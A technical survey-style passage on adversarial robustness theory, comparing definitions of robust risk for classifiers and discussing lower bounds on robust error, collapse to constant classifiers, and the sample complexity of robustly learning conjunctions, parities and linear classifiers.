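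At ε = 0.5, where the adversary can turn every image grey, no classifier can be more accurate than the best constant classifier. Yet the first network that Shaeiri and colleagues trained for this radius appeared to be 80% accurate under the attack used in training. A PGD attack with smaller steps and 1,000 iterations reduced this to 30%, and one with 2,000 steps that followed the exact gradient reduced it to between 14% and 20%. The network had learned to resist the weak attack it was trained on, and since the true robust accuracy at this radius can't be much above 10%, the original measurement was about 70 percentage points too high.

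The CIFAR-10 results are harder to interpret. Shaeiri and colleagues started from a ResNet-50 that they had trained at a radius of 8/255, then continued training it at a larger radius.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Unaltered images | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At 8/255 only | 87% | 53% | 18% | 1% |
| At 8/255, then at 16/255 | 75% | 56% | 32% | 10% |
| At 8/255, then at 32/255 | 33% | 28% | 24% | 16% |

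At a radius of 32/255, a network trained only at 8/255 has 99% robust error, so a constant classifier would do better. The network whose training continued at 32/255 appears slightly better than a constant, but it misclassifies two thirds of unaltered images. Its 16% robust accuracy is also only an upper limit, because a stronger attack might lower it. Gradually raising the radius did not work on CIFAR-10, where the networks either had poor robust accuracy or overfitted.

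These numbers could mean that the best possible classifier at 32/255 is itself nearly constant, or that five additional epochs of training were not enough to find a much better one. Choosing between these explanations requires an estimate of the lowest robust risk that does not depend on any particular network.

### The lowest possible error on the training images

The matching test for collapse gives such an estimate. Bhagoji and colleagues applied it to 2,000 training images from each of two classes per dataset: the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST, dresses and sneakers in Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), and cats and horses in CIFAR-10. With two balanced classes, a constant classifier has an error of 50% rather than 90%.

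Under the maximum norm, the lowest possible error for threes and sevens was almost zero at every radius below 0.5 and jumped to 50% at 0.5. Nearly every pair of a three and a seven has some pixel that is almost black in one image and almost white in the other, a difference close to 1. For cats and horses, the lowest possible error was zero up to a radius of 0.2, so a cat image and a horse image from the training set nearly always differ by more than 0.4 in at least one colour value.

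The jump for digits is sudden because their pixels are mostly close to black or white. If every pixel were exactly black (0) or white (1), a classifier could round each altered pixel to the nearer value and recover the original image whenever the radius ε was below 0.5. For a model of random two-valued pixels, Shaeiri and colleagues prove that the best robust error equals the best standard error until the radius reaches half the gap between the two values, and is 1/2 from there on. This is a reasonable approximation for MNIST digits, although they have some grey at the edges of their strokes.

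Dai and colleagues extended the computation to all ten classes and the full training sets, using Euclidean distance. Checking every set of up to ten images for a shared reachable point takes too long, so they computed lower bounds from only pairs of images, or from sets of up to three or four. At the smaller radii, including the larger sets barely changed the bounds. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 3, they found about 3 million sets of three images and 10 million sets of four that share a reachable point, but including them left the bound unchanged.

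They also needed an upper bound on the lowest achievable robust error. One way to get it is to put the training images in random order and keep each image that comes before all the images it conflicts with. No two of the kept images conflict, so some function is robustly right on all of them. An image with d conflicts is kept with probability 1/(d + 1), and averaging this over the images gives a robust accuracy that some function must reach. Dai and colleagues refine this by making some images more likely to come early. Even without that refinement, if a sample with ten balanced classes has fewer than nine conflicts per image on average, some function is robustly right on more than a tenth of the images, so a constant is not optimal on that sample.

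At small radii, their upper and lower limits nearly coincided. The upper limit rose sharply above a radius of about 3 on MNIST and 4.5 on CIFAR-10, so the best possible error is less certain there. Commonly used radii are smaller, as the following table shows.

| Training images | Distance | Radii in common use | Lowest possible error there | Constant certain to be optimal from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
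| MNIST, 3 and 7 | maximum norm | 0.3 | about 0 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10, cats and horses | maximum norm | 8/255 ≈ 0.03 | 0 | 0.5 |
| MNIST, all classes | Euclidean | 1.52 and 2.0 | 0 | 14 |
| CIFAR-10, all classes | Euclidean | 1.0 and 2.0 | 0 | 27.7 |

The zeros in the last two rows mean that almost no pair of training images from different classes is within a Euclidean distance of 4, which is twice the larger radius.

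Trained networks fall far short of these limits. Some networks come with a certificate, a proof that no perturbation within the radius changes the output on a given image. In 2023, Dai and colleagues looked up the best certified results on a public leaderboard. For MNIST, the error was 27% at a radius of 1.52 and 44% at 2.0. For CIFAR-10, it was 60% at 1.0 and 80% at 2.0. Some function has zero error on the training images at all of these radii.

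In another experiment, Dai and colleagues used three CIFAR-10 classes (planes, birds and ships) with 1,000 images each. They trained a network with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances accuracy on unaltered images against stability. At a radius where the lowest possible error was near zero, the network's error was not much better than 60%, compared with 67% for a constant classifier. Larger networks did slightly better at small radii and no better at large ones.

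Training also failed to converge in the two-class experiments with Euclidean perturbations when Bhagoji and colleagues used a radius above 3.8 on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST or 1.5 on CIFAR-10. They suspected that, at these radii, too many altered images lie close to the boundary between the classes. This may well be right for MNIST, where many digits belong to a conflicting pair at slightly larger radii. It can't be the whole explanation for CIFAR-10, because training failed at the smallest radius there even though its two classes are the best separated of the three pairs. Dai and colleagues later found a lowest possible error of zero at a radius of 2.0 for all ten classes, so some function robustly classifies essentially all of the cats and horses correctly at 1.5. Training failed to find such a function even on the training images, which is a clear case of the second cause.

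The same reasoning applies to the weak CIFAR-10 results at 32/255, a radius of about 0.125. Training images of cats and horses start to conflict only at 0.2, so conflicts between them do not force a network to be nearly constant at this radius.

All these limits are on classification error, while training minimises cross-entropy, so they can't be compared directly with the training loss. The cross-entropy bounds of García Trillos and García Trillos can. If the loss stays near log 10 while the bound is much lower, the network is stuck. If the bound is also near log 10, the radius is too large for any classifier to do much better. As with the error bounds, considering only small sets of classes saves time and still gives a valid lower bound.

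### What a finite sample leaves open

These computations concern particular training images. A new image may lie between two of them and conflict with both, so the lowest possible error on all images of a given kind could be higher than on the training images.

The bias is downward, since the lowest possible robust error on a random sample is, on average, no higher than the lowest possible on the whole distribution. The function with the lowest robust risk on the distribution has an average error on random samples equal to that risk, and the best function for each sample does at least as well on it. A high lower bound on a large sample is therefore good evidence that the task is hard, but a lower bound of zero is much weaker evidence that it is easy.

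The lower bound computed from a sample may be far below the lowest achievable robust risk. As an extreme example, suppose that images consist of 3,072 random values between 0 and 1, as many as in a CIFAR-10 image, and that a coin toss decides each label. No classifier is right more than half of the time, even without an adversary, so a constant is optimal at every radius. But two such images are typically about 22.6 apart in Euclidean distance, so a sample of 4,000 would almost certainly contain no conflicting pair at a radius of 10. The computed lower bound would then be zero, achieved by a function that memorises the sample.

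The networks in the two-class experiments labelled 99.9% of unaltered digits and 97% of unaltered cats and horses correctly, so a constant function does not have the lowest risk on these images at radius zero. It could still have the lowest robust risk at a positive radius. A function that correctly labels every point in the balls around the training images might be useless on new images, and it might be too complicated for any practical network to represent.

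Certified results on test images are therefore better evidence against collapse. A certificate covers every perturbation within the radius, so the certified error cannot be lower than the true robust error. On CIFAR-10, the certified error at a Euclidean radius of 2.0 is 80%, while a constant classifier's error is 90%. Apart from sampling error in the test set, this proves that a constant does not minimise the robust risk at that radius. The corresponding certified error on MNIST is 44%, which leaves even less doubt. Results from attacks alone cannot prove this, because a stronger attack might raise the error, but the 90% accuracy on MNIST at ε = 0.4 would have to fall to about 10% to match a constant classifier.

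At the radii in common use, an image classifier with constant output has most likely failed to train properly. Nobody yet knows how good the best classifier is in the wide range between those radii and the ones where a constant is certain to be optimal, because the bounds become loose there and trained networks are too weak to show what the best classifier could achieve.

### Keeping the old label on a changed picture

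A network that is far from constant can still ignore changes that matter. For example, a classifier might round each pixel to black or white before classifying the digit. Suppose the image is a white 1 on a black background and ε is 0.4. An adversary can dim the stem to brightness 0.6 and add a horizontal bar of brightness 0.4 at the top. A person would probably read it as a 7, because a grey bar on black is easy to see. The classifier rounds the bar to black and the stem to white, so it still outputs 1.

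The constant-in-the-ball risk counts that answer as correct because the original was a 1. A classifier can therefore achieve low error on MNIST at large radii only by ignoring marks that people can see.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, tested trained networks for this failure. They looked for changes to an image that alter its true label but not the network's output, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. They found such changes within the radius for which the networks had been trained, and networks trained for robustness were more vulnerable to them than ordinarily trained ones.

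Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) continued this work in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. To alter a digit, they searched for a similar training image from another class, allowing for small shifts and rotations. They then moved the digit's pixels towards that image without leaving the permitted ball, and asked people to label the results. People often gave the altered digit a new label. A network certified for that radius must still give such an image its original output, so if it classified the original correctly, the certificate guarantees that it misclassifies the altered version.

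The perturbations that Shaeiri and colleagues recorded are consistent with this. They attacked two MNIST networks at a radius of 0.45, one trained at 0.3 and the other trained further at 0.4. Both attacks tended to obscure the digit, and the attack on the second network erased it more precisely. Shaeiri and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because the attack reveals which parts of the image the network uses. The erasure also suggests that, at these radii, an adversary can change the network's prediction only by removing the digit that made the original label correct.

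## Does comparing with the true label of the perturbed input avoid the collapse, and at what cost?

The classifier that rounds pixels kept the label 1 on an image that people would read as a 7. This is correct under the constant-in-the-ball risk but an error under the exact-in-the-ball risk, which compares the classifier's output at an altered input z with the true label of z.

If h is the target c, no z satisfies h(z) ≠ c(z), so the target's exact-in-the-ball risk is 0 at every radius and under every distribution. Risk cannot be negative, so the target is always a minimiser. A constant ties with it only if all strings that lie within the radius of some possible input share one true label. Under the uniform distribution, every string is a possible input. So when the target is a parity function or a conjunction, it is the only function whose exact-in-the-ball risk is 0, even though a constant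 minimises the constant-in-the-ball risk from radius 1.

For any other function, the risk depends on its error region E, the set of strings on which h and c differ. The adversary succeeds from x exactly when some member of E lies within ρ of x. If E_ρ is the set of all strings within ρ of E, then

standard risk = Pr(E), and exact-in-the-ball risk = Pr(E_ρ).

Only the mistakes expand here, not the whole regions where h outputs 0 and 1, as they do with the constant-in-the-ball risk.

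### The two risks side by side

Gourdeau compares the risks in a table with four rows, given here in words:

| Question | Constant-in-the-ball | Exact-in-the-ball |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is the target's own risk always 0? | no | yes |
| Does the target always minimise the risk? | no | yes |
| Are labelled examples enough to compute the loss on a sample? | yes | no |
| Which function minimises the risk as ρ approaches n? | a constant | the target |

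The first two answers for the constant-in-the-ball risk mean "not always". The target has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 0 whenever its label stays the same throughout the ball around every input that can occur. The target minimises the exact-in-the-ball risk at every radius, so the last row doesn't mean that it does so only at large radii. As the radius grows, fewer and fewer other functions have a low exact-in-the-ball risk.

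Either risk can be zero while the other is positive. To see both cases, suppose again that only 000 and 111 occur, each with probability 1/2, that the target is the first bit, and that the adversary may flip one bit.

| Classifier | Constant-in-the-ball risk | Exact-in-the-ball risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target (first bit) | 1 | 0 |
| Majority of the three bits | 0 | 1 |
| Constant 0 | 1/2 | 1 |

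The majority vote fails on the exact-in-the-ball risk because the adversary can change 000 to 100, whose true label is 1, while the majority stays 0. It can change 111 to 011 in the same way. The inputs 000 and 111 are three flips apart, more than 2ρ, so a gap between the classes is not enough to make the risks agree. The target must also have the same label throughout each ball, but here the target is the first bit, so flipping that bit changes the label.

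### Labels that nobody has

A learner needs the true label of every string in the ball around a training example to compute the exact-in-the-ball loss there. With 100 bits and up to three flips, the ball contains 166,751 strings, and the training set gives the label of only one. The learner could get the other labels through membership queries, which request the label of any string it chooses. This works in principle on the hypercube because the ball is finite.

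Gourdeau and colleagues point out that enumeration fails for real-valued inputs because the ball contains infinitely many points. Even if all coordinates are rational numbers, a search would eventually find a mistake if there is one but could never confirm that there is none. They also consider it unclear how to compute the constant-in-the-ball loss for general functions on R^n, although that loss needs no new labels.

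Someone also has to answer the queries. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* describes a 1992 experiment by Baum and Lang in which a learning algorithm generated handwritten characters for people to label. The characters often looked meaningless to the labelers.

Finding a positive loss is much easier than ruling one out. If people label an altered digit differently from the classifier, that one digit proves an exact-in-the-ball error at the original digit. The experiments in which people relabelled altered MNIST digits therefore give a lower limit on this risk, but no number of such digits can give an upper limit.

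### How small errors grow

At ρ = n, an adversary can change any input into any other string, so every function that differs from the target has risk 1, whether it is wrong on one string or on all of them. This risk therefore can't be used to rank imperfect classifiers.

For some targets this happens at a much smaller radius. Diochnos and colleagues show that a learned conjunction other than the target has risk 1 once the radius exceeds the number of variables in the shorter of the two conjunctions. If the target has ten variables, every wrong conjunction has risk 1 at a radius of 11 or more, whether it contains one extra variable or ninety.

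Under the uniform distribution, every imperfect classifier has high robust risk once the allowed perturbation is large enough. Diochnos and colleagues prove this with an isoperimetric inequality, a lower bound on how much a set of a given size grows when all points within a given distance are added to it. On the hypercube, the sets that grow least are Hamming balls, such as the set of all strings with at most k ones. An error region that contains 1% of all strings must therefore expand at least as fast as a Hamming ball of the same size.

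Expanding the set of strings with at most k ones by r flips gives the set of strings with at most k + r ones. The number of ones in a random string has mean n/2 and standard deviation √n/2, and for large n it is close to normally distributed. The 1% of strings with the fewest ones therefore end about 2.33 standard deviations, or just under 1.17√n ones, below the mean. So about 1.17√n flips expand this set to half of all strings, and about 2.34√n flips expand it to 99%. For a string of 10,000 bits, these are about 117 and 234 flips. Diochnos and colleagues also prove bounds that hold for every n, with 1.52√n and 3.04√n in place of these large-n values.

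The general formula for large n is

r ≈ (√n/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(μ′) − Φ⁻¹(μ) ),

where μ is the standard risk, μ′ is the risk the adversary wants to reach, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. More accuracy helps surprisingly little. If the classifier errs on only one string in a million instead of one in a hundred, the adversary needs about 238 flips instead of 117 to reach a risk of 50%. As strings get longer, the required share of the bits shrinks as well, from about 12% for 100 bits to 1.2% for 10,000.

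The constant-in-the-ball risk has a problem at the same scale. For the majority vote of 10,001 bits, no function has a noticeably lower risk than a constant at radius 100, which is about √n. Under the risk that compares with the true label of the perturbed input, the target itself does better than a constant at such radii, but few other functions do.

These are also the best cases for the classifier, because when the errors form a Hamming ball, the neighborhoods around them overlap heavily. Scattered errors can produce a much higher exact-in-the-ball risk. A perfect code is a set of strings chosen so that every string is within one flip of exactly one member. For n = 1,023, there is a perfect code that contains one string in 1,024. A classifier that errs only on this code has a standard risk of 0.1% and an exact-in-the-ball risk of 100% at radius 1.

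Because the target has zero exact-in-the-ball risk, minimising that risk over all functions avoids the collapse, but a constant can still be selected if the learner's class excludes the target. Suppose the target outputs 1 on the tenth of all 1,023-bit strings with the most ones, and the learner has only two functions. One is the constant 0, and the other agrees with the target except on the perfect code. The constant mislabels 10% of strings, and its exact-in-the-ball risk at radius 1 is about 11%. The other function mislabels only 0.1% of strings, but its risk is 100%. Minimising the exact-in-the-ball risk therefore selects the constant, even though the other function mislabels about a hundredth as many strings.

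Diochnos and colleagues caution that their bounds concern uniformly random strings and do not cover the distributions that generate images or speech.

### What one-bit robustness demands of a learner

A learner must also be able to achieve low risk from data. In PAC (probably approximately correct) learning, the standard theory, a learner receives a class of functions that contains the target and labelled examples drawn from an unknown distribution. With high probability, it must return a function with low standard risk. A guarantee is distribution-free if it holds for every distribution. For many simple classes, distribution-free learning needs only a moderate number of examples.

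If the exact-in-the-ball risk replaces the standard risk, this fails even for dictators, which are functions that copy one input bit. Gourdeau and colleagues prove it with two dictators, c₁, which outputs the first bit, and c₂, which outputs the second. One of them is the target. Suppose that the first two bits are equal in every input that occurs and the other bits are random.

Both functions give every training example the same label, so no amount of data reveals which is the target. But flipping the first bit of any input produces a string on which they differ, and whatever h outputs there, it disagrees with one of them. Every input therefore adds to the risk of h against c₁, to its risk against c₂, or to both:

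R(h, c₁) + R(h, c₂) ≥ 1.

The learner's risk, averaged over the two possible targets, is at least 1/2. A standard learner does not have this problem, because either dictator has a standard risk of 0.

On the same data, the learner can minimize the constant-in-the-ball risk without looking at any examples, but the result is not useful. Each input conflicts with an equally likely one that differs from it in both of the first two bits, so a constant classifier is optimal, with a risk of 1/2.

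Gourdeau and colleagues extend the impossibility result to almost every class. They prove that a class is efficiently robustly learnable under every distribution, even at radius 1, if and only if it is trivial, meaning that for each n it contains at most two functions and these differ on every string. The two constant functions form such a class, and one example is enough to tell them apart.

To see why, take two functions from a non-trivial class that agree on one string and disagree on another. If we change the first string into the second one bit at a time, the functions must stop agreeing at some step. Let z be the last string before that step. If z is the only input that occurs, the training data cannot distinguish the two functions, yet flipping one bit of z gives a string on which they differ. The published proof uses a distribution that gives every string some probability but puts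 most of it on strings close to z on the relevant bits. Unlimited data would then reveal the target, but no number of examples that grows only polynomially with n is enough.

These results rely on contrived distributions, which Gourdeau acknowledges are badly behaved and quite unnatural. In the dictator example, one bit is a copy of another, and the learner fails only on strings where the two bits differ. Gourdeau remarks that such strings may not be meaningful instances of the problem, in which case it would be unfair to demand correct answers on them. That is a sensible reason to restrict the distributions, but it also reveals a weakness in the definition, which counts errors on any string within reach of a perturbation, even a meaningless one.

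### Conjunctions and the logarithmic threshold

Learning can still take many examples under the uniform distribution, which has no copied bits. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* proves that the number needed for monotone conjunctions grows exponentially with the radius ρ. For any κ below 2, once ρ is large enough, every learner needs at least 2^(κρ) examples to guarantee a low exact-in-the-ball risk.

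The proof again uses two targets that the data rarely distinguish. Take two conjunctions of 2ρ variables each that share no variables. Each outputs 1 on one string in 4^ρ, so a sample much smaller than 4^ρ will probably contain only strings that both label 0. But at least half of all strings have ρ or more ones among the second conjunction's variables. From nearly all of these, the adversary can change the remaining zeros among those variables to ones, so that the second conjunction outputs 1 and the first still outputs 0.

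For ρ = 10, each conjunction has 20 variables. A learner with 363,000 examples has at least an even chance of seeing only zero labels under both targets. If it does, any classifier it returns has a risk of more than 1/4 against at least one of them. For ρ = 20, the same argument shows that even 380 billion examples are not enough. An earlier lower bound for a broader family of classes grew exponentially in ρ²/n, so it was uninformative until the radius ρ reached about √n.

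For the constant-in-the-ball risk, the same problem needs no examples at all, because the constant 0 is optimal whichever conjunction is the target.

Gourdeau and colleagues prove a matching positive result for log-Lipschitz distributions. When ρ is of order log n, a polynomial number of examples is enough to learn monotone conjunctions robustly. A distribution is log-Lipschitz if the probabilities of any two strings one flip apart differ by at most a fixed factor α. The uniform distribution has α = 1. The definition allows some dependence between bits, but no bit can be an exact copy of another.

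The learner, FIND-S, starts from the conjunction of all n variables. If the target is short, examples labelled 1 are common enough to eliminate every superfluous variable, so FIND-S returns the target and the risk is 0. If the target is long, FIND-S may keep many superfluous variables, but the adversary can rarely exploit them. The learned conjunction contains all of the target's variables, so it can err only where the target outputs 1, and flipping a few bits seldom produces such a string.

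When inputs are 1,000 uniformly random bits and ρ = 10, which is about log₂ 1,000, a target of five variables gives label 1 to one example in 32. For a target of 40 variables, only 0.11% of strings can reach label 1 within ten flips. The hard targets lie in between. With 20 variables, more than half of all strings can reach label 1 within ten flips, but only about one example in a million has that label. Since a million is about n², the number of examples needed stays polynomial when ρ is about log n, but not when ρ grows faster than that.

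*Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* extends the positive result to decision lists whose rules each test a fixed number of bits. It leaves open whether every efficient PAC learner is also robust to log n flips under the uniform distribution, though the results for every class studied so far suggest that it is.

Parity functions are among the easiest targets to learn robustly when predictions are compared with the true label of the perturbed input, even though they force a constant classifier when predictions are compared with the original input's label. Under the uniform distribution, two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all strings, so a learner that returns a parity function with standard risk below 1/2 must have found the target. Its exact-in-the-ball risk is then 0 at every radius. Gourdeau proves that parity functions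 are also robustly learnable in this sense under all log-Lipschitz distributions.

### Asking about nearby strings

If random examples provide too little information, the learner might be allowed to make membership queries, which return the true labels of inputs it chooses. If it can query any point on the hypercube, it can identify a monotone conjunction with n queries. The string of all ones has label 1, and setting one of its bits to 0 changes the label exactly when that bit is in the target conjunction.

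*When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* restricts the questions to strings near the training examples, which are more likely to mean something to the person answering. Even with these local membership queries, learning conjunctions under the uniform distribution still takes a number of examples and queries exponential in ρ. A string labelled 1 may be close to a training example, but a learner that doesn't know the relevant variables has to guess which bits to flip to reach it.

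In a local equivalence query, which is more demanding, the learner submits a whole function h and a training example x, and an oracle reports whether h agrees with the target everywhere within distance λ of x. If not, the oracle returns a string on which they differ. With two dictators and λ = 1, one query identifies the target. The learner submits c₁, and if c₂ is the target, the oracle returns a string whose first two bits differ.

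If λ is smaller than ρ, the adversary can reach strings that the learner cannot check, and distribution-free learning remains impossible for a wide range of classes. If λ equals ρ, each query returns the exact-in-the-ball loss at x, so the learner can correct its function until its loss on the training sample is zero. This makes distribution-free guarantees possible for many classes, including conjunctions. For linear classifiers on real-valued inputs, the learner may need an unbounded number of queries, so the paper limits how precisely the adversary can specify a perturbation.

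The paper suggests approximating the oracle with an adversary that generates strings on which h and the target differ, and regards this as a form of adversarial training. Adversarial training for image classifiers takes much less work because it needs no new labels. An oracle for the exact-in-the-ball loss must know the true label throughout the ball, so equivalence queries shift the work of finding the missing labels from the learner to the oracle.

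### What a guarantee relative to the best function is worth

For the constant-in-the-ball risk, distribution-free learning is possible without such an oracle. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) proves this for every class with a finite VC dimension. These are exactly the classes that a standard PAC learner can learn. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way, and the number of examples needed may be exponential in it.

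The learner must sometimes return a function outside the class. In the construction that proves this, every function in the class labels a set of widely spaced points +1, but most also label some nearby points −1. A learner restricted to the class has to pick a function that is robust around points it hasn't sampled, and its sample doesn't determine which functions are. It could return the constant +1 if it were allowed to leave the class.

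Gourdeau explains why this positive result does not carry over to the exact-in-the-ball risk. The method of Montasser and colleagues adds every altered copy of each input to the training sample and gives each copy the original input's label. With the exact-in-the-ball risk, each copy would need its own true label.

The two kinds of guarantee also promise different things. In the general version of the definition used by Montasser and colleagues, the learner's function ĥ must, with high probability, satisfy

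R(ĥ) ≤ (lowest risk in the class) + ε.

This guarantee limits how much worse ĥ is than the best function in the class, but not how bad that best function is. One example is the class of parity functions on n bits, with uniformly random inputs and ρ = 1. If the class includes the parity of no bits, which is the constant 0, the lowest risk in the class is 1/2, and a learner can meet the guarantee by always returning the constant 0 without reading its data. If the class leaves out the constant, every function in it has a risk of 1, so any function at all meets the guarantee.

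A standard learner with noisy labels has a guarantee of the same form, which can also be weak. If a coin toss decides each label, no function predicts the labels better than a constant, because they are unpredictable. Under a parity function, however, the string completely determines its label.

The guarantee can be nearly meaningless even when a constant is not exactly optimal. For the majority vote of 101 bits at radius 5, the lowest possible risk is 47.7%, so a constant satisfies the guarantee whenever ε is at least 2.3 percentage points.

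Montasser and colleagues also define a version that assumes some function in the class has a robust risk of 0. The learner must then achieve a risk of at most ε. A constant can do this only if the other label has a probability of at most ε, so the guarantee is as informative as an ordinary accuracy guarantee. But the assumption fails for every non-constant target under the uniform distribution.

The lowest exact-in-the-ball risk is always 0 when the class contains the target, so every guarantee bounds the risk itself. A learner can't meet such a guarantee by returning a constant function when the task is hard. This makes the guarantee stronger, but it is also why so few classes can have one under every distribution.

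### Stability or fidelity

The case for the constant-in-the-ball risk is strongest when there is a wide margin between the classes. Users then want a classifier that gives the right answer and keeps giving it when the input changes slightly. Gourdeau's example is CIFAR-10, where no small change turns a boat into a dog. If the true label is constant throughout every ball, the two risks are equal, so the constant-in-the-ball risk gives the same value without needing extra labels. Collapse is not a danger either, because the target then has a risk of 0, and a constant function can have a risk of 0 only if one label never occurs.

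The exact-in-the-ball risk, by contrast, does not measure stability, so a user who needs stable outputs cannot rely on it. It gives a parity function a perfect score even though flipping one bit changes the function's output on every string.

The case for the exact-in-the-ball risk is strongest when many inputs lie close to a real boundary. Gourdeau's example is MNIST, where a few strokes can turn a 3 into an 8. Gourdeau and colleagues prefer this risk because they want the adversary's power to come from making the classifier and the target disagree, rather than from changing the correct answer. Diochnos and colleagues make it their default. They argue that defining an error is separate from estimating it, so the difficulty of obtaining true labels justifies using another risk as an approximation, but not as the goal.

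That argument is convincing only if the altered input is a new case and not a damaged copy of an old one. Suppose a bank uses a classifier to decide on loans, and one input is the applicant's income. If the income has changed, the decision should be based on the new figure, as the exact-in-the-ball risk requires. If the applicant has lied, the bank wants the decision that fits the true income, so the constant-in-the-ball risk is the right measure. The altered record is the same in both cases, so the bank can't choose between the two risks from the record alone and has to know how the change came about.

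## Can the definition exempt perturbations that change the true label?

The exact-in-the-ball risk avoids the collapse by requiring the classifier to output the true label of the perturbed input. Several papers propose weaker definitions that still compare the output with the original label, but don't penalise the classifier when a perturbation changes the true label or exceeds a limit that depends on the input's surroundings.

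### Counting only the changes that keep the label

In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019) object that the usual definition of robust risk assumes the true label stays the same throughout the ball. They think this assumption is the main reason earlier work found a conflict between accuracy and robustness.

Their definition uses a base classifier g, which supplies the true labels. For pictures, g is human vision. Changing x to z counts as adversarial for a classifier h only if

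- h is right at x, so h(x) = g(x);
- the true label stays the same, so g(z) = g(x);
- h is wrong at z, so h(z) ≠ g(x).

The adversarial risk is the probability that the adversary can reach such a z. Inputs that h already mislabels do not count, because Suggala and colleagues subtract the standard loss at x from the loss at z. A learner then minimises

standard risk + λ × adversarial risk,

where λ ≥ 0 is a weight that the user chooses. If g is the target c and λ = 1, the sum is

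Pr( there is a z in B_ρ(x) with c(z) = c(x) and h(z) ≠ c(x) ),

which can be called the label-preserving risk. Any z that counts here also counts for the constant-in-the-ball risk and for the exact-in-the-ball risk, so the label-preserving risk is never larger than either. The earlier example in which only 000 and 111 occur, the target is the first bit and the adversary may flip one bit shows how much smaller it can be.

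| Classifier | Constant-in-the-ball | Exact-in-the-ball | Label-preserving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Target (first bit) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority of the three bits | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Constant 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |

The label-preserving risk excludes the majority vote's mistake on 100 because the adversary can reach 100 only from 000, which has the other label. For the same reason, it excludes the mistake of the classifier that rounds pixels and still outputs 1 when the digit has become a 7.

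The target's label-preserving risk is 0 at every radius, so no constant can beat it. A constant's label-preserving risk equals its standard risk. Under the uniform distribution, this is 1/2 for any parity function, and 2^(−k) for the constant 0 when the target is a conjunction of k bits. For the parity of all bits, flipping any one bit changes the label, so at radius 1 the label-preserving risk equals the standard risk. If the parity uses only some of the bits, a classifier must also keep its output when the adversary flips one of the unused bits.

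Suggala and colleagues prove more generally that if g is a Bayes classifier and the learner may choose any function, then every minimiser of the sum is a Bayes classifier, whatever λ is. The same holds for the logistic loss if the probability of each label is always at least some fixed distance from 1/2.

The guarantee applies only to the best function, and an imperfect one can still have a higher risk than a constant. The earlier classifier, which errs only on a perfect code, has a standard risk of 0.1%. If the target copies the first of the 1,023 bits, the adversary can move almost every string outside the code to a code string by flipping one bit other than the first, which preserves the true label. The classifier's label-preserving risk is therefore 99.9%, compared with 50% for a constant.

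Suggala and colleagues show why ordinary training may not produce a robust classifier, even though a Bayes classifier minimises both terms. In one of their examples, many input features are unrelated to the label, and a linear classifier gives each of them a tiny weight. Its standard risk is within two percentage points of the best possible. But the effects of small changes to all the irrelevant features add up, so an adversary can flip the output on at least 95% of inputs without changing the true label. Also, if the data occupy only part of the space, many classifiers have the same standard risk but differ greatly in robustness.

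### When the exemption makes no difference

Without the condition g(z) = g(x), the adversarial risk becomes the instability term, and the sum with λ = 1 is the usual constant-in-the-ball risk. Suggala and colleagues prove that the sum's minimisers are still Bayes classifiers if some Bayes classifier has a margin, meaning that its output almost never changes within the perturbation radius of an input. If no Bayes classifier has a margin, no minimiser is a Bayes classifier once λ exceeds some threshold λ₀.

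For parity under the uniform distribution, one can find this weight exactly. Suppose the parity uses k bits, the radius is 1 and h mislabels a share a of all strings. If h is robustly right at a string, it gives the same output after each of the k relevant flips and is therefore wrong at all k of those neighbours. Each mislabelled string is such a neighbour of at most k strings, so h is robustly right on at most a share a. At least 1 − 2a of the strings are then correct but unstable, and the sum is at least

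a + λ(1 − 2a).

For λ below 1/2, this is smallest at a = 0, so the target is the only minimiser. For λ above 1/2, each constant scores 1/2 and no function scores lower. A user could therefore avoid the collapse for parity by giving instability less weight, without knowing any extra labels. But how small the weight must be depends on the target. For a conjunction of k bits, the target scores lower than the constant 0 only if λ is below 1/(k+1), which is 1/11 for ten bits.

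Suggala and colleagues saw the same two effects in an experiment with linear classifiers. They drew 100,000 points from two squares separated by a gap of width 2. In each square, the more common label had a probability of 70%. Training with the usual risk gave a standard risk of 30%, the best possible, for radii up to 1, which is half the width of the gap. At larger radii the standard risk could rise, but it stayed at 30% when λ was small.

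### Consistent attacks on linear classifiers

Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, work out how much of a classifier's vulnerability remains after a similar exemption. The true label depends on a score w*·x, a weighted sum of the d input values, and the learned classifier outputs the sign of another weighted sum, ŵ·x. They call an attack consistent if it changes the classifier's output but leaves the true score unchanged, so the perturbation must be perpendicular to w*.

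Such an attack can exploit only the part of ŵ that is perpendicular to w*, written ŵ⊥. In Euclidean distance, a consistent attack of size at most ε exists at x exactly when

ε‖ŵ⊥‖ ≥ |ŵ·x|.

An unrestricted attack needs only ε‖ŵ‖ ≥ |ŵ·x|. If ŵ points in the same direction as w*, then ŵ⊥ is zero and no consistent attack exists.

For Gaussian inputs and labels without noise, the restriction acts like a smaller radius. The error under consistent attacks at radius ε equals the usual robust error at radius ε√(1−m²), where m is the correlation between ŵ and w*. Suppose the inputs have a typical length of 1 and ε = 1/√d, which is 1% of that length when d is 10,000. Their formula then gives these chances that an attack can change the output:

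| Correlation with the true weights | Any attack | Consistent attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 68% | 61% |
| 0.9 | 68% | 34% |
| 0.99 | 68% | 11% |
| 1 (the target) | 68% | 0 |

Under the usual definition, the target has a robust error of 68% at this radius, compared with 50% for a constant function. All of the target's error comes from attacks that change the true label. But for a classifier with a correlation of 0.5, the exemption removes very little of the error.

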